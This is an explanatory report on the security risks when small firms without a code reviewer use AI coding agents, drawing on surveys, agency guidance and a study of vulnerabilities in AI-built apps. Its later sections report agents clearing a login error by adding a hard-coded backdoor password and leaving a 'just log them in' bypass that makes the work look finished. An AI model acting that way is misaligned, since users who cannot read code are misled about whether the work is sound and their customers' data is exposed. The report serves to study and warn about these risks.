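# Safety risks of AI coding agents in small firms with no one to review the code

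## How small firms use coding agents, and what is lost without a reviewer

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes software by itself from instructions in ordinary language. Professional programmers adopted these agents first, but small firms with no programmer on staff now use them too, for programs that send invoices, calculate payroll, count stock and store customer records. People in these firms can see whether a screen looks right and a button works, but it usually takes someone who can read code to tell whether the program calculates overtime correctly in every case or whether a stranger could open the customer list.

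Vibe coding is building software by instructing an AI and accepting the code without reading it. Companies often use the term more loosely. *You Don't Have To Be a Developer To Benefit From Vibe Coding* (Patterson, 2026), a piece for the telephone company Verizon, applies it to any software that a person creates by describing it in plain language. The narrower sense matters more for safety because nobody reads the code. Review capacity means having someone, inside the firm or hired, who can read code and refuse to let it go live. When a firm vibe-codes without review capacity, nobody checks the agent's work for mistakes before they can cost the firm money.

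### From a typed request to a running app

A hypothetical heating contractor has nine people: an owner, an office manager and seven fitters. The fitters write their hours and parts on paper, and every Friday the office manager types up invoices from their sheets. One Friday she instead asks a coding agent for an app that lets the fitters enter hours and parts on their phones and turns each finished job into an invoice.

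The agent is a language model with tools for opening files, running commands and looking things up. It may ask a question or two, about tax rates or logins, before it draws up a plan. It then writes the pages for the phones, the rules that calculate a total and the layout of the database. For standard tasks such as producing a PDF, it downloads packages, which are ready-made code by other people that the program then relies on. It runs the program, reads the error messages, edits the files and runs it again, sometimes dozens of times without consulting anyone. If the app needs access to a bank feed or an email account, the agent asks for a secret, meaning a password, key or token that lets software into another system. The office manager then gets a preview, tests it with two jobs, asks for bigger buttons and publishes the app.

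The app is now a production system, which means it is the live software and data that the business runs on, not a test copy. The agent stopped when the program ran without errors and appeared to do what she had asked, and her preview tested much the same things. But she had not said who may see which customer's address, so the agent decided that without her. If it chose badly, the app has a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets someone read, change or do what they should not be able to. Programmers call this kind broken access control, where the software fails to check whether a user may see or do something. A preview will rarely reveal it, because the person trying the app is looking at records she is allowed to see.

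### App builders, general agents and ready-made assistants

She could have typed her request into quite different products, and the choice largely decides what the AI can touch.

App builders such as Lovable, Replit and Bolt run in a web browser. The vendor typically supplies the agent, database, hosting and publish button, so an app can be on the public internet the same afternoon. Bolt.new's *How one owner replaced almost $3,000 a month in software and services*, a customer story on the company's own site, reports that 92% of its builders have a working first version within 24 hours.

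General agents such as Claude Code and Codex usually work in a folder on somebody's computer. The office manager could point one at the firm's spreadsheets and ask for a small program that totals the timesheets on payday. The program doesn't have to be put on the internet, which removes one danger, but the agent works among the firm's real files with whatever access she has given it.

A ready-made assistant operates the firm's existing accounting software. Anthropic launched Claude for Small Business in the spring of 2026, with 15 prepared workflows and connections to QuickBooks, PayPal, HubSpot, Docusign and other services. One workflow compares the cash position in QuickBooks with incoming PayPal payments, builds a 30-day forecast, ranks overdue invoices and queues reminders. Another does reconciliation, checking one set of financial records against an independent one and flagging mismatches.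 In Axios' *Anthropic wants small businesses to use Claude*, the company's head of small business, Lina Ochman, names "the 15-person HVAC company" among the customers the software industry had passed over. The invented contractor closely resembles that kind of heating, ventilation and air conditioning company.

Anthropic's main safeguard for this product is a rule that "you approve before anything sends, posts, or pays." Employees also cannot use Claude to see records that they cannot see in QuickBooks. The approval rule suits a firm without engineers because the owner understands what he is approving. He knows whether a customer had a new pump fitted and what it cost, but he could not judge three hundred lines of code. It is less clear how firm the rule is, because the same announcement says that owners can approve the plan first or, when ready, "let it run end-to-end". Axios reported only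 the stricter version, in which users approve the plan and also sign off before money or messages go out. The two descriptions are consistent if an end-to-end run still requires the final sign-off, and an owner would do well to check this with a trivial invoice before connecting the payment account.

### How many firms do this

No published survey or payment study seems to give the number of small firms that, like the heating contractor, run finance software that an AI wrote and no one reviewed. The available figures measure broader things, and they differ widely.

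The closest available figure for small firms' use of coding agents is for coding tools more broadly. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2025), 20% of all 3,870 firms surveyed used coding tools such as Cursor, Replit and GitHub Copilot, which the survey listed alongside other technologies, including search engines and spell checkers. BizTech's *1 in 5 SMBs Use Generative AI Coding Tools* (2025) misreports the 20% as a share of the small firms that use generative AI. Since 58% of the firms reported using generative AI, roughly a third of those AI users would have a coding tool.

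Even read correctly, the Chamber's 20% figure for coding tools is hard to accept as a national rate. The Chamber surveyed firms online in June 2025, and 37% of them used a cryptocurrency platform, which suggests that the sample favored firms inclined to adopt new technology. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of American businesses used AI in any business function between December 2025 and May 2026, and under 20% of those with four or fewer employees did. The Chamber's figure for coding tools alone thus matches the Bureau's later figure for AI of every kind. Part of the gap arises because the Bureau asks only about the past two weeks. Its survey is also far larger, with about 117,000 businesses answering one round, though *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) puts the response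 rate at only around 10%. When the Federal Reserve (2026) compared several surveys, estimates of AI adoption ranged from 18%, counting each firm once, to 78%, weighting firms by their number of employees, which gives a small firm like the heating contractor very little weight.

Surveys of workers give a closer view of what people do with the tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation (2026) had Ipsos survey 1,070 employees of small businesses in May 2026 for its Main Street AI Monitor. Half of them used AI at work, as did 43% of those at firms with two to nine people. Among the users, 64% mainly drafted, summarised and brainstormed, and 6% automated workflows with minimal human involvement. That 6% is about 3% of all respondents, or some thirty people, and an automated workflow need not involve any new code. Only about one respondent in ten had been offered formal training. The survey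 counted firms with up to 499 employees as small, and many firms near that limit have an IT department.

JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) uses payment records from the bank accounts of 4.6 million firms, which avoids relying on what people report about themselves. By the end of 2025, 17.7% of the firms had ever paid for an AI service, up from 5.2% in 2023. Among firms with employees, the share was 26.1%. The median user spent about $30 a month. The method misses free tools, AI features inside other software, and anything a firm built for itself. Spending also doesn't show which firms are vibe coding, because $30 could cover a chatbot subscription used to draft letters or a Bolt plan, which starts at $20, used to build payroll software.

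One would expect accountants to notice a rush into home-made finance software. In July 2026, Gaetano reported in *Should accountants vibe-code their own software?* that more accounting firms were turning to apps made with Claude, Replit or Cursor. Gaetano's *Vendors aren't losing sleep over vibe-coding — yet*, published a day later, described the effect on the market as small so far. Taken together, the evidence indicates that firms like the heating contractor are a minority, probably a small one, though nobody can give a figure.

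An owner can hardly arrange a check on a payroll program he doesn't know an employee has built with AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while workers in 23% of firms used it for their own tasks, sometimes without any formal decision by the firm. Owners and workers also disagree about what drives adoption. Fwu and Cosar (2026) report that 29% of 750 small-business owners and operators saw leadership as the main force behind AI adoption in their firm. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation's survey, only 11% of workers agreed, and 19% credited employees experimenting on their own.

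### Owners who built their own tools

The most complete example of a firm replacing a purchased finance system comes from a vendor's marketing. According to Bolt.new, Sky Lubreski and a partner bought Scratch Golf, an online shop for custom golf simulators that ran on about ten separate tools. Over one or two months, Lubreski had the agent write replacements, one job at a time, and cancelled each subscription once its replacement had proved to work in practice. A ledger inside the new app replaced QuickBooks. Of the nearly $3,000 a month saving in the title of Bolt.new's account, $2,500 had gone to an advertising agency and about $390 to core software subscriptions.

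Lubreski says that when he asked the agent to repair a function, it sometimes wrote a new one that worked backwards. It also guessed at the technical addresses of outside services. He now has to keep the whole structure in his head or chase bugs one after another. The story mentions no accountant or second reader for the ledger. A part-time employee uses the app every day, and friends run copies in their own businesses, so a mistake could now affect several firms.

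One account from a user rather than a vendor is *Software Bonkers* (Mod, 2026), in which the writer Craig Mod describes building his own accounting program with Claude Code in about five days. He has income and bank accounts in several countries, which no accounting program on sale could handle. His program converts currencies at historical rates, matches international transfers and sorts expenses for American and Japanese tax. The damage an error could do is limited because the program runs entirely on his own machine, he makes spot checks, and its output goes to his accountants. He writes that Quicken, the program he gave up, was itself unreliable, often failing to connect to his accounts and silently losing chunks of data.

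Mod and Lubreski both have more technical training than the office manager. Mod has a degree in computer science. Lubreski has a minor in it, and he wrote requirements and tested systems as a consultant at Accenture, which gave him a good part of the skills a reviewer needs. Mike Masnick is more like the office manager. He made his tool "with zero coding skills", according to Techdirt's *How I Built A Task Management Tool For Almost Nothing* (2025). But his tool only manages tasks, so a mistake in it would not leave anyone underpaid. These accounts also come from people who were pleased with the result. An owner whose home-made payroll software went wrong has little reason to write about it, and no vendor would publish the story.

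### What a reviewer does

In an ordinary software team, a programmer proposes a change before it becomes part of the program. The team's system shows the old lines next to the new ones, and a colleague reads them, asks questions, and approves the change or sends it back. Many teams set the system to block unapproved changes. Reviews still miss mistakes, because reviewers skim and get tired, and agents now write code faster than people can read it. But review serves several purposes, and the heating contractor loses some of them more fully than others.

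Without a reviewer, nobody reads the code at all. A reviewer of the invoice app would check whether a fitter could open another customer's invoice by changing the job number in the web address. Nobody at the contractor does this, because nobody there knows it needs checking. A second AI can do part of this work, and a hired programmer can do all of it for a fee.

The office manager can still decline to publish a release, but if it looks fine on the screen, she has nothing else to judge it by.

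A firm without a reviewer also loses someone who remembers what is unfinished, and this loss is easier to overlook. Half-finished software contains many shortcuts that someone means to fix later, such as a login check switched off for testing, a dummy customer with an easy password, or a tax rate that is valid only for this year. In a team, the colleague who approved the change tends to remember the shortcut or has added it to the list of open tasks. A coding agent may well mention it in its long final message, but the office manager, who wanted an invoice, stops reading when she reaches the link. A later session works from the code and any notes the earlier one left. If the shortcut is not in the notes, the agent has to recognise it from the code and may mistake it for something she wanted.

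Without a reviewer, a firm also loses someone who can help trace errors. A team can look up who approved a change, and that person knows roughly where the fault will be. When a fitter's pay comes out short, the contractor's owner has to answer for an error he cannot explain, and he can only fix it by going back to the agent that made it.

Official figures suggest that firms of this size rarely have anyone to fill the gap. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) includes 1,154 micro businesses, those with fewer than ten employees, and sought answers from the person most responsible for cyber security in each. That person had an IT job in 3% of them, and was far more often the chief executive (22%), the owner (16%) or another senior manager (18%). The 3% figure is based on respondents' job titles, and the statisticians warn against treating it as an exact count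 of specialist staff. It also measures security staffing rather than coding skill, and an IT technician may be no better at reading code than the owner. Micro businesses make up 81% of UK businesses with employees, according to the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*.

Outside help is more common. In the same survey, 44% of micro businesses had an external cyber security provider, as did 64% of small businesses, the next size up. Such a provider is the heating contractor's most likely source of code review, but a contract to look after laptops, email and backups doesn't automatically cover reading the code of an invoice app, so the owner would have to ask. One micro business owner told the UK government's interviewers that they had turned to the grandchildren for security advice and found that they "go too deep". Among businesses of all sizes that used AI, were adopting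 it or were considering it, 24% had security practices for its risks, and 31% had no plans to introduce them.

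## Deciding which jobs to give a coding agent

A firm that cannot review an agent's code can still judge what a program is for and what would happen if it went wrong. This requires knowing the business, as the heating contractor's owner and office manager do. They should do this before anyone builds anything, because it is hard to take an app away from seven fitters who already use it.

The contractor keeps its books in QuickBooks, and an outside accountant closes the year. A local IT company looks after the laptops and email but has never looked at any code. The office manager keeps a list of about 900 households, with addresses, phone numbers, boiler models and, for people who are out at work all day, the code of the key safe by the door. The owner prices installations with a spreadsheet he made years ago, and he pays some thirty suppliers through the bank's website. Between them they think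 of five jobs for a coding agent:

- a stock dashboard that shows which parts are in the storeroom and in each van
- a quote calculator that prices an installation from the size of the house and the parts it needs
- an invoice generator, which is the phone app the office manager asked for on that Friday
- a customer portal, where households log in to see their service history and book a visit
- supplier payments, a program that reads the suppliers' bills and pays them from the firm's account

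### Four questions about each job

The risk of a job depends partly on whose data the program holds, which includes everything it can open, even records it never displays. A thief has little use for a count of copper elbows, but a burglar could learn from the customer list which houses have a key safe and how to open it. If the stock dashboard logs in to QuickBooks to look up purchase prices, its password may also open the customer records, in which case the dashboard counts as holding them.

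One consideration is whether the program can move money. Some programs send payments themselves, but more often a program produces a figure or an account number that somebody else uses to make a payment. An invoice generator has no connection to the bank, for example, but a wrong account number on every invoice could send a month's income to someone else.

The risk of a job depends partly on whether outsiders can reach the finished program. A program in a folder on the office computer is fairly hard to get at, whereas an app with a web address is open to anyone who finds the address. Even a nine-person firm could be attacked this way. *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), guidance for small businesses from Australia's cyber security agency, says that hackers can use AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities quickly, especially in websites, and to target many victims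 at once. An attacker therefore wouldn't need to have heard of the contractor.

Jobs differ in how easily a mistake can be undone. A firm can recount a shelf or reissue an invoice, but it can't take back a leaked list of key-safe codes, and the bank may not recover a payment to the wrong account. The outcome often depends on how soon someone notices the mistake. *The AI ownership question*, a review of AI news from CPA.com, an affiliate of the American Institute of CPAs, gives the example of a depreciation script that breaks without crashing and puts a wrong number on a tax return.

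If all four answers are harmless, the office manager can go ahead. If one is not, she should first try to shrink the job, for instance by leaving out customers' names or keeping the program off the internet. If the answer is still harmful, someone at the firm has to run a check that would catch that harm. If outsiders could reach other people's data, or the program could send money without a person's approval, the firm should buy a product instead or leave the job undone, because a single flaw can do lasting damage before anyone has looked.

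The firm's owner should not leave it to the agent to decide whether a job is safe. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026) warns that AI models tend to agree with their users, and it recommends neutral questions that don't suggest a preferred answer. For example, "What could a stranger do with this app?" is a better prompt than "This is safe to publish, isn't it?" The owner should also reassess the risk whenever the job grows, because new features can add new risks. For instance, a stock dashboard can spend money once it has a button that reorders parts.

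### What the Canadian and British agencies advise

The Canadian guidance, issued in October 2026, recommends that organisations increase review, testing and approval as the risk of vibe coding rises. A prototype, or an internal tool that uses no sensitive data, carries less risk than a login tool that handles secrets or personal information, or one that supports critical infrastructure.

This suits a small firm well at the low end of the spectrum. Further up, it assumes technical expertise that the contractor lacks, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also says that secure, production-ready code still requires such expertise. When a firm's own people can't check the code, it has to hire a reviewer or buy the product instead. American and Australian agencies give similar advice about AI agents in general. Their joint guidance of May 2026 recommends starting with lower-risk tasks and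 progressing from there, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

In a blog post of 24 March 2026, Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that AI-generated code currently posed "intolerable risks" for many organisations. He was hopeful about the future, though, and saw "glimpses of a new paradigm", as Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* reports.

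ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* reports that people with little or no technical experience, like the contractor, often end up with code that is unreliable, hard to maintain or critically flawed. Experienced programmers tend to find the output far below the standard they need. The NCSC also found that the number of defects per line of code has stayed roughly level, while the amount of code in systems doubles every 42 months on average. The number of defects therefore roughly doubles too, and agents let people who have never written software add to the total.

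Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, told a security conference that software written by hand is "consistently vulnerable". Computer Weekly's *Cyber pros must grasp the vibe coding nettle, says NCSC chief* reports that the industry has never fully resolved subscription software's problems with logins, access controls, wrong settings and third parties. The NCSC thinks AI-written code could end up more tightly locked down than the best of today's products. This would require tools that write secure code by default and hosting platforms that enforce fixed rules on what a program may do, such as a list of the only web addresses it may contact.

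Fixed rules would help the contractor a great deal because they hold even when the code is bad and nobody has read it. But the companies that make agents and hosting platforms have to build them, so an office manager can only pick a product that already has them.

The NCSC expected any shift away from subscription software to take several years. The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks* reports the NCSC's guess that the surviving vendors would be those whose service is critical to a business, meets regulatory requirements or draws on a large amount of data across customers. These criteria are also a rough guide to what a small firm should keep buying.

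Both agents and the tools available to attackers have improved since March. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), it advised them to expose less to the internet. The question about outsiders therefore matters more than it did in the spring.

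### Sorting the contractor's five jobs

| Job | Whose data? | Can it move money? | Can outsiders reach it? | Can a mistake be undone? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock dashboard | The firm's own | No | No, if it stays on the office computer | Yes, by recounting | Build freely |
| Quote calculator | House sizes and prices, no names | Indirectly, through a wrong price | No | Yes, until the customer accepts | Build, and check each quote |
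| Invoice generator | Customers' names and addresses | Indirectly, through totals and account numbers | Yes, in the phone version | A wrong invoice yes, a leak no | Shrink it, then build with checks |
| Customer portal | 900 households | No | Yes, that is its purpose | No | Buy |
| Supplier payments | Suppliers' bank details | Yes | Indirectly, through the bills they send | Often not | Buy |

The stock dashboard makes a good first project. If it shows six pumps and the shelf holds four, a fitter finds out the same day and nobody outside the firm is affected.

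The owner can check the quote calculator himself because he has priced boilers for years and would notice a figure that looked wrong. He needs to read every quote before it goes out, even after dozens have been correct, because once a customer accepts a price that is too low, the firm may have to honour it.

Narrowing the job makes the most difference for the invoice generator. As the office manager first described it, the app put customer records on the internet so that fitters could fill them in from their phones. But the fitters only need to enter a job number, their hours and the parts. If the app stores only those, she can match job numbers to customers in QuickBooks and send the invoices from there. An intruder would then find no customer records in the app but could still alter the hours, so the logins still matter. Someone also still has to check the totals.

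The same approach doesn't work for the customer portal, which has to be on the internet and show households their own records. Its safety therefore depends on an access check that nobody at the contractor can read. Companies that sell software to the heating trade offer portals with bookings and service histories. The contractor should rent one and keep the key-safe codes out of it.

Handling supplier payments is unsafe at any scale if the program pays by itself, but an agent can do the work that comes before payment. BCG's *Vibe Coding Is Coming to Finance. CFOs Need Guardrails* describes a tool that pulls transactions from several ledgers, matches what one part of a company owes against what another part expects, and flags the discrepancies. The booking stays in the main ledger. The contractor's version would compare an exported list of bills with the orders and mark duplicates and changed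 account numbers. The owner would then pay through the bank, as he does now.

### Spreadsheets, subscriptions, freelancers and agents in the accounts

The stock dashboard and the quote calculator could be spreadsheets instead of apps. A spreadsheet works badly when eight people edit it, but the office manager can click on a total and see where it came from. She can also have the agent write or repair the spreadsheet, which is probably the best option for the quotes because she can still follow the arithmetic.

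A software subscription pays for maintenance by people who can review the code, which no one at the firm can do. Ellen Choi, whose consultancy Edgefield Group advises accounting firms on AI, points out in Gaetano's *Vibe Coding and Its Discontents* (2026) that software vendors use AI to write code too. Their engineers constantly correct the result, which a practitioner with no training in software cannot do. *Your $30K Software Has a $300K Blind Spot*, written by the host of an accounting podcast, calls the vendor's maintenance team the actual product. But the same piece describes how its author lost data because of a podcast platform's badly designed interface, and how the support staff deflected the blame. A vendor can also raise its prices or sell itself to another company.

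Freelancers can read code, but many now use agents too, so the owner should ask whether they read what the agent writes. The bigger difficulty is who will look after the tool later. *Build vs. Buy* (2026), a framework from CPA.com for accounting firms, warns that firms often lose a tool when the person who built it leaves, and it asks who will own the tool in three years. Choi's own company chose a cheaper option than hiring a freelancer to build its learning site. Her team built the site with Lovable and Claude Code and had several engineers look at it periodically as advisers. A few hours of such advice on the invoice generator may help the contractor more than a freelancer's finished app.

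The remaining choice is an agent that works inside the accounting software the firm already has, such as Claude for Small Business in QuickBooks. This adds no new program to maintain, because QuickBooks already stores the customers and calculates the invoice. The agent can access the firm's real books, though, so the owner has to approve everything before it goes out, as Anthropic's rule requires. Newer products let agents operate all of a firm's programs from plain-English descriptions. *Could AI Clone QuickBooks?* discusses one of them, Artifact's Omni, and leaves open whether it works at scale. The contractor should try an agent in QuickBooks for the ordinary Friday invoices before building anything.

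### What accounting firms report about their own tools

Accounting firms are a useful comparison because they handle money and confidential records, and many have no software staff. Some report large savings. *Your $30K Software Has a $300K Blind Spot* describes a founder who was quoted $300,000 a year for an audit platform and built his own for under $30,000. Outside accounting, Bratton reports in *How Small Firms Use Claude to Quit Salesforce* that Greenleaf Management, a property manager with about 55 employees, saves around $100,000 a year with a replacement that costs about $300 a month.

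These firms were moving away from very expensive products. A nine-person contractor pays much lower fees, so it has less to save. Choi doubts that even accountants build their own tools mainly to save money. She concluded that building her own site was no cheaper than buying one. Firms tell her that a home-made tool has perhaps 70% of a vendor's features, but they prefer it because those are the features they wanted. She also finds such tools brittle, because they suit one person's workflow and break when someone changes it a little.

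Accounting firms mostly build small tools. Choi has seen scripts that turn scanned documents into the right layout for a trial balance, and a site for swapping AI prompts that holds no client data. As of July 2026, she had not seen a firm replace its general ledger, the main record of all its transactions, although Sky Lubreski did so at his golf shop. *Build vs. Buy* likewise recommends buying general ledgers and tax software, and building one-off tools for problems peculiar to the firm and whatever sets it apart from its competitors. For regulated or sensitive work, it advises buying when in doubt. *What you can't vibe code* (2026), written from an engineer's perspective, similarly recommends mature software for data storage, finance and security because errors in these areas do so much harm.

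The strongest argument for buying is upkeep. Banks change the format of their exports and tax offices revise their forms, and each time somebody has to repair the program. *The AI ownership question* reports a model in which the software consultant James Shore assumes that each month's worth of code needs about 10 days of maintenance in its first year and 5 days in each later year. If the contractor built all five programs and each was a month's work for an ordinary programmer, upkeep would take 50 days in the first year and 25 days a year after that, in a firm whose only office employee already has a full-time job.

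Shore's figures are a crowd's estimate of programmers' time, and an agent may do many of the repairs in minutes, but only after someone notices the fault. When a 75-step automation broke at Earmark, a company that generates courses for accountants, only the man who had built it could notice that it had stopped working and fix it.

CPA.com's remedy, which needs no technical skill, is to give every home-made tool a named owner, a retirement date, and an agreement to buy a vendor's version if the tool no longer has an owner or the date passes. For the invoice generator, the office manager would be the owner and the date might be the end of the next tax year. CPA.com offers no evidence that firms with such a rule do better, but the rule costs nothing and guards against the firm still using a tool after everyone has forgotten how it works.

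### Whether a firm without a reviewer should build at all

A firm could reasonably decide to build nothing. The NCSC called the risk intolerable for many organisations, and a firm where nobody can read code is probably one of them. The office manager can answer the four questions reliably only if she knows what a program can reach, and she may be wrong about that. Choi says of accountants who build their own software that "they don't know what they don't know." The rate of flaws in AI-written code matters too, but even if it were low, the contractor couldn't tell whether its own app was flawed.

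The usual reply to concerns about unreviewed code is that nobody reviews the firm's spreadsheets either. Researchers have found errors in business spreadsheets for decades, and *Your $30K Software Has a $300K Blind Spot* compares the home-made app to an Excel model that only one person understands and everyone else is afraid to touch. The owner's pricing spreadsheet is like that, and he has used it for years to price every boiler he sells.

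The reply is sound for programs that resemble a spreadsheet, meaning those that run on the firm's own computer, calculate something and leave a person to act on the result. It justifies the stock dashboard and the quote calculator, but not the customer portal, which answers requests from strangers at any hour, or a program that pays suppliers without being asked.

A complete ban would also be hard to enforce. The worst case Choi describes is a firm with no clear policy, where people build tools on the side without the leadership knowing. This could easily happen at the contractor, since anyone with a browser can start building an app in a lunch break. If the owner lets the office manager build the stock dashboard, she is more likely to ask him before she starts on the portal.

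## How often AI-written code is insecure

Researchers' estimates of how often AI-written code contains vulnerabilities range from under 2% to 91%. Much of the spread comes from what the researchers count. Suppose the heating contractor's invoice app has 5,000 lines of code in 50 files, and a reviewer finds two vulnerabilities in different files. Then 100% of the firm's home-made apps are vulnerable, 4% of the files are, and the code has 0.4 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines. Someone who wants to tamper with the fitters' hours needs only one vulnerability, so the share of apps is more useful to the owner than the other two figures.

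### Reading a vulnerability rate

Studies that count files or edits tend to report low rates. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) recounts a study in which Schreiber and Tippe checked 7,703 AI-written files on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Python files did worst, with 12.1% containing a known type of weakness. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 104 of 675 pull requests (proposed changes to a program), or 15.4%, set off at least one new warning. In *The Quiet Contributions* (2026), 98.53% of the AI pull requests that drew no discussion left the project with as many vulnerabilities as before. Most edits are too small to affect security, and an edit that repairs one flaw while adding another also counts as no change. An agent that builds an invoice app from scratch writes thousands of lines at once, so the rate for a single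 edit is a poor guide to the contractor's risk.

The rate also depends on how researchers decide that code is vulnerable. Many use a scanner, a program that searches code or a running app for known kinds of flaw. *Broken by Default* (2026) instead used a mathematical solver to prove that an attacker could exploit the flaws, and reported a flaw rate of 55.8%. Six commercial-grade scanners together flagged only 7.6% of the code samples and missed 97.8% of the proven flaws. The gap between the solver and the scanners may be smaller for an invoice app, because the flaws that the paper confirmed with real crashes involved memory corruption, which the usual languages for web apps largely prevent.

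People write vulnerable code too, so a vulnerability rate for AI-written code means little without a human rate to compare it with. Few studies include one. The choice of humans also matters, because a professional team with reviewers should write more secure code than a hobbyist working alone. The contractor would want to compare an agent's app with what the firm would otherwise use, usually a subscription from a vendor that employs reviewers. No published study seems to make that comparison.

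### An audit of 200 live apps

The research closest to the contractor's situation looks at whole apps that an AI wrote almost alone. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, searched GitHub for traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave in a project, and found 74,800 candidates. They dropped tutorials, undocumented projects and very small or very large ones. Of the rest, they kept the 9,041 apps in which an AI had made the first saved change and at least 90% of both the changes and the lines of code. The median app had about 8,250 lines and took just over eight days to build. About 96% were web apps, and 984 of those were live on the internet. The researchers picked 200 of the live ones at random.

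Two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, examined each app twice, with a different set of security instructions each time. They produced 11,150 reports, which the researchers reduced to 2,125 candidates by merging duplicates and removing flaws the AI hadn't introduced. Another agent then checked whether a user's input could reach the faulty code and tried to build a harmless attack on the live app. Two of the researchers independently reviewed the 1,287 candidates it passed on and confirmed the 1,186 that both judged exploitable. These checks eliminated 44% of the 2,125 candidates, so when an AI gives an owner a long list of security problems, many may not be exploitable.

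Of the 200 apps, 182 (91.0%) had at least one vulnerability, and the median among those was six. The researchers rated 65.77% of the flaws critical or high, or nearly four serious flaws per app. Broken access control was the most common type, affecting 64% of the apps. About three quarters of the access control flaws were in server code, which someone trying out the app can't see. Injection, in which the program treats text typed by a visitor as a command, affected 54%. Missing or ineffective login checks affected 51.5%. One of the live apps belonged to a healthcare provider and exposed a large volume of customer information. It also had a flaw that gave an attacker full control of the server.

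Apps with up to 5,000 lines of code had 0.85 flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.22 in apps with more than 20,000 lines. But the small apps had far fewer flaws in total, averaging 2.13 each against 12.38, and the total matters more to a firm that runs one app. The rate for small apps is also uncertain, because it is based on 15 apps with 32 flaws between them. Large apps may have a lower rate because they contain more code that has little to do with security, such as page layouts. For the contractor, the result supports keeping the invoice generator small, though a small app can still be insecure.

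The count looks reliable. Two outside security researchers examined 20 of the projects without seeing the reports and found nothing the audit had missed. The audit method also found 95.70% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable practice app. A remaining worry is that Claude Code helped judge apps it had built, although a rival agent and two people also checked them.

The audit did not test apps written by people, so it is harder to say how much worse these apps are. The authors cite figures from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of web security risks. In OWASP's data, 3.74% of applications had broken access control. The audit found a rate about 17 times as high, but the authors warn against comparing the two directly, because OWASP covers different applications and finds flaws by different methods.

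The sample also consists of apps whose owners made both the code and the app public. Few small firms publish the code of their payroll program. The same agents write private code, so there is little reason to expect fewer mistakes in it, but attackers can't read it to find them. The 91.0% is a fair warning about the phone version of the invoice app, but a poor guide to the contractor's stock dashboard, which isn't on the internet at all.

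### How the flaws got in

Deng and colleagues also studied how each flaw arose, using the code, its comments and its change history. They sorted the 1,186 flaws into eight failure modes.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | The agent omits a protection that nobody asked for | 658 | 55.5% |
| Demo-oriented design | The agent builds something fit only for a demonstration | 174 | 14.7% |
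| Incomplete change propagation | The agent adds a protection in one place and misses others that need it | 110 | 9.3% |
| Function-fix side effects | The agent clears an error by weakening a protection | 100 | 8.4% |
| User-dependent security | The agent leaves a safety step to a user who doesn't know about it | 72 | 6.1% |
| Forgotten obligations | The agent postpones a protection and never adds it | 50 | 4.2% |
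| Hallucination | The agent relies on a technical feature that doesn't exist | 13 | 1.1% |
| Insecure instructions | The user asks for something unsafe and gets it | 9 | 0.8% |

In one live app, a forgotten obligation left a login page that never checked passwords. The page looked up the visitor's email address and let the visitor in. The code included a comment that a password check should follow once the database had a place to store passwords, with the note "For now, just log them in." Nobody added the check. The owner of such an app could use it for months without noticing, because logging in with the right password still works. Forgotten obligations account for few of the flaws, but the authors rated 90% of these obligations critical or high in severity.

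In another app, the login service produced an error, and the agent worked around it by adding a second way to log in, with a fixed username and password written into the code. The contractor's office manager could cause the same thing by typing "the login doesn't work, please fix it". When she tried the login again, it would work, and she would believe the problem was fixed.

Sometimes an agent's code is safe only if the user knows to take a further step. One agent wrote a backup program that copied the whole database into files inside the project folder. A programmer would have known to exclude those files before publishing the project, but the user published everything, including customers' names, email addresses and scrambled passwords.

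Hidden security rules cause more flaws than the other seven modes together because people leave these rules out when they ask for software. The office manager describes what the fitters should be able to do. She doesn't mention that they must not be able to open each other's timesheets, that the server must check each time who is asking, or that the app must store passwords in scrambled form. She may never have heard of these rules, and anyone who has would think them too obvious to mention. She wouldn't notice a missing rule in the preview, and the same omission can recur on every page that needs the rule.

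The 55.5% figure partly reflects the evidence the researchers had. They had the finished project but usually not the conversation that produced it, so they were likely to classify a flaw under hidden security rules if no comment revealed its cause. They acknowledge that they could identify an insecure instruction only if the user had left it in the project. The figure also doesn't mean that agents break a hidden rule 55.5% of the time. When the researchers had a newer model redo 70 of the original jobs, it reproduced the flaw in about a quarter of the standard runs.

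### Agents at work in established programs

An audit of finished apps can't separate the agent's ability from the user's choices. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents directly on a set of 186 tasks called SusVibes. Each task comes from an open-source Python project in which a human programmer added a feature with a vulnerability that was later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description that said what it should do but didn't mention the security risk. They then ran one set of tests to check whether the feature worked and another to check whether the vulnerability had returned.

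The researchers tested 12 combinations of agent and model. SWE-agent, a research tool, solved the most tasks when it ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025. It solved 57.0% of them, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure, so 79.3% of the working solutions had a vulnerability. An earlier version of the paper gave 61% and 10.5%, and Endor Labs, a security company, quoted those figures when it introduced its own version of the test.

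Some failures are subtle. In one task, the agent wrote the password check for Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The secure version takes about the same time to respond whatever the visitor types. The agent's version responded immediately in certain cases, so an attacker who timed the responses could work out which usernames existed. SusVibes counts this as a failure just as it would count a login that ignores the password, although a slow leak of usernames would do the contractor much less harm.

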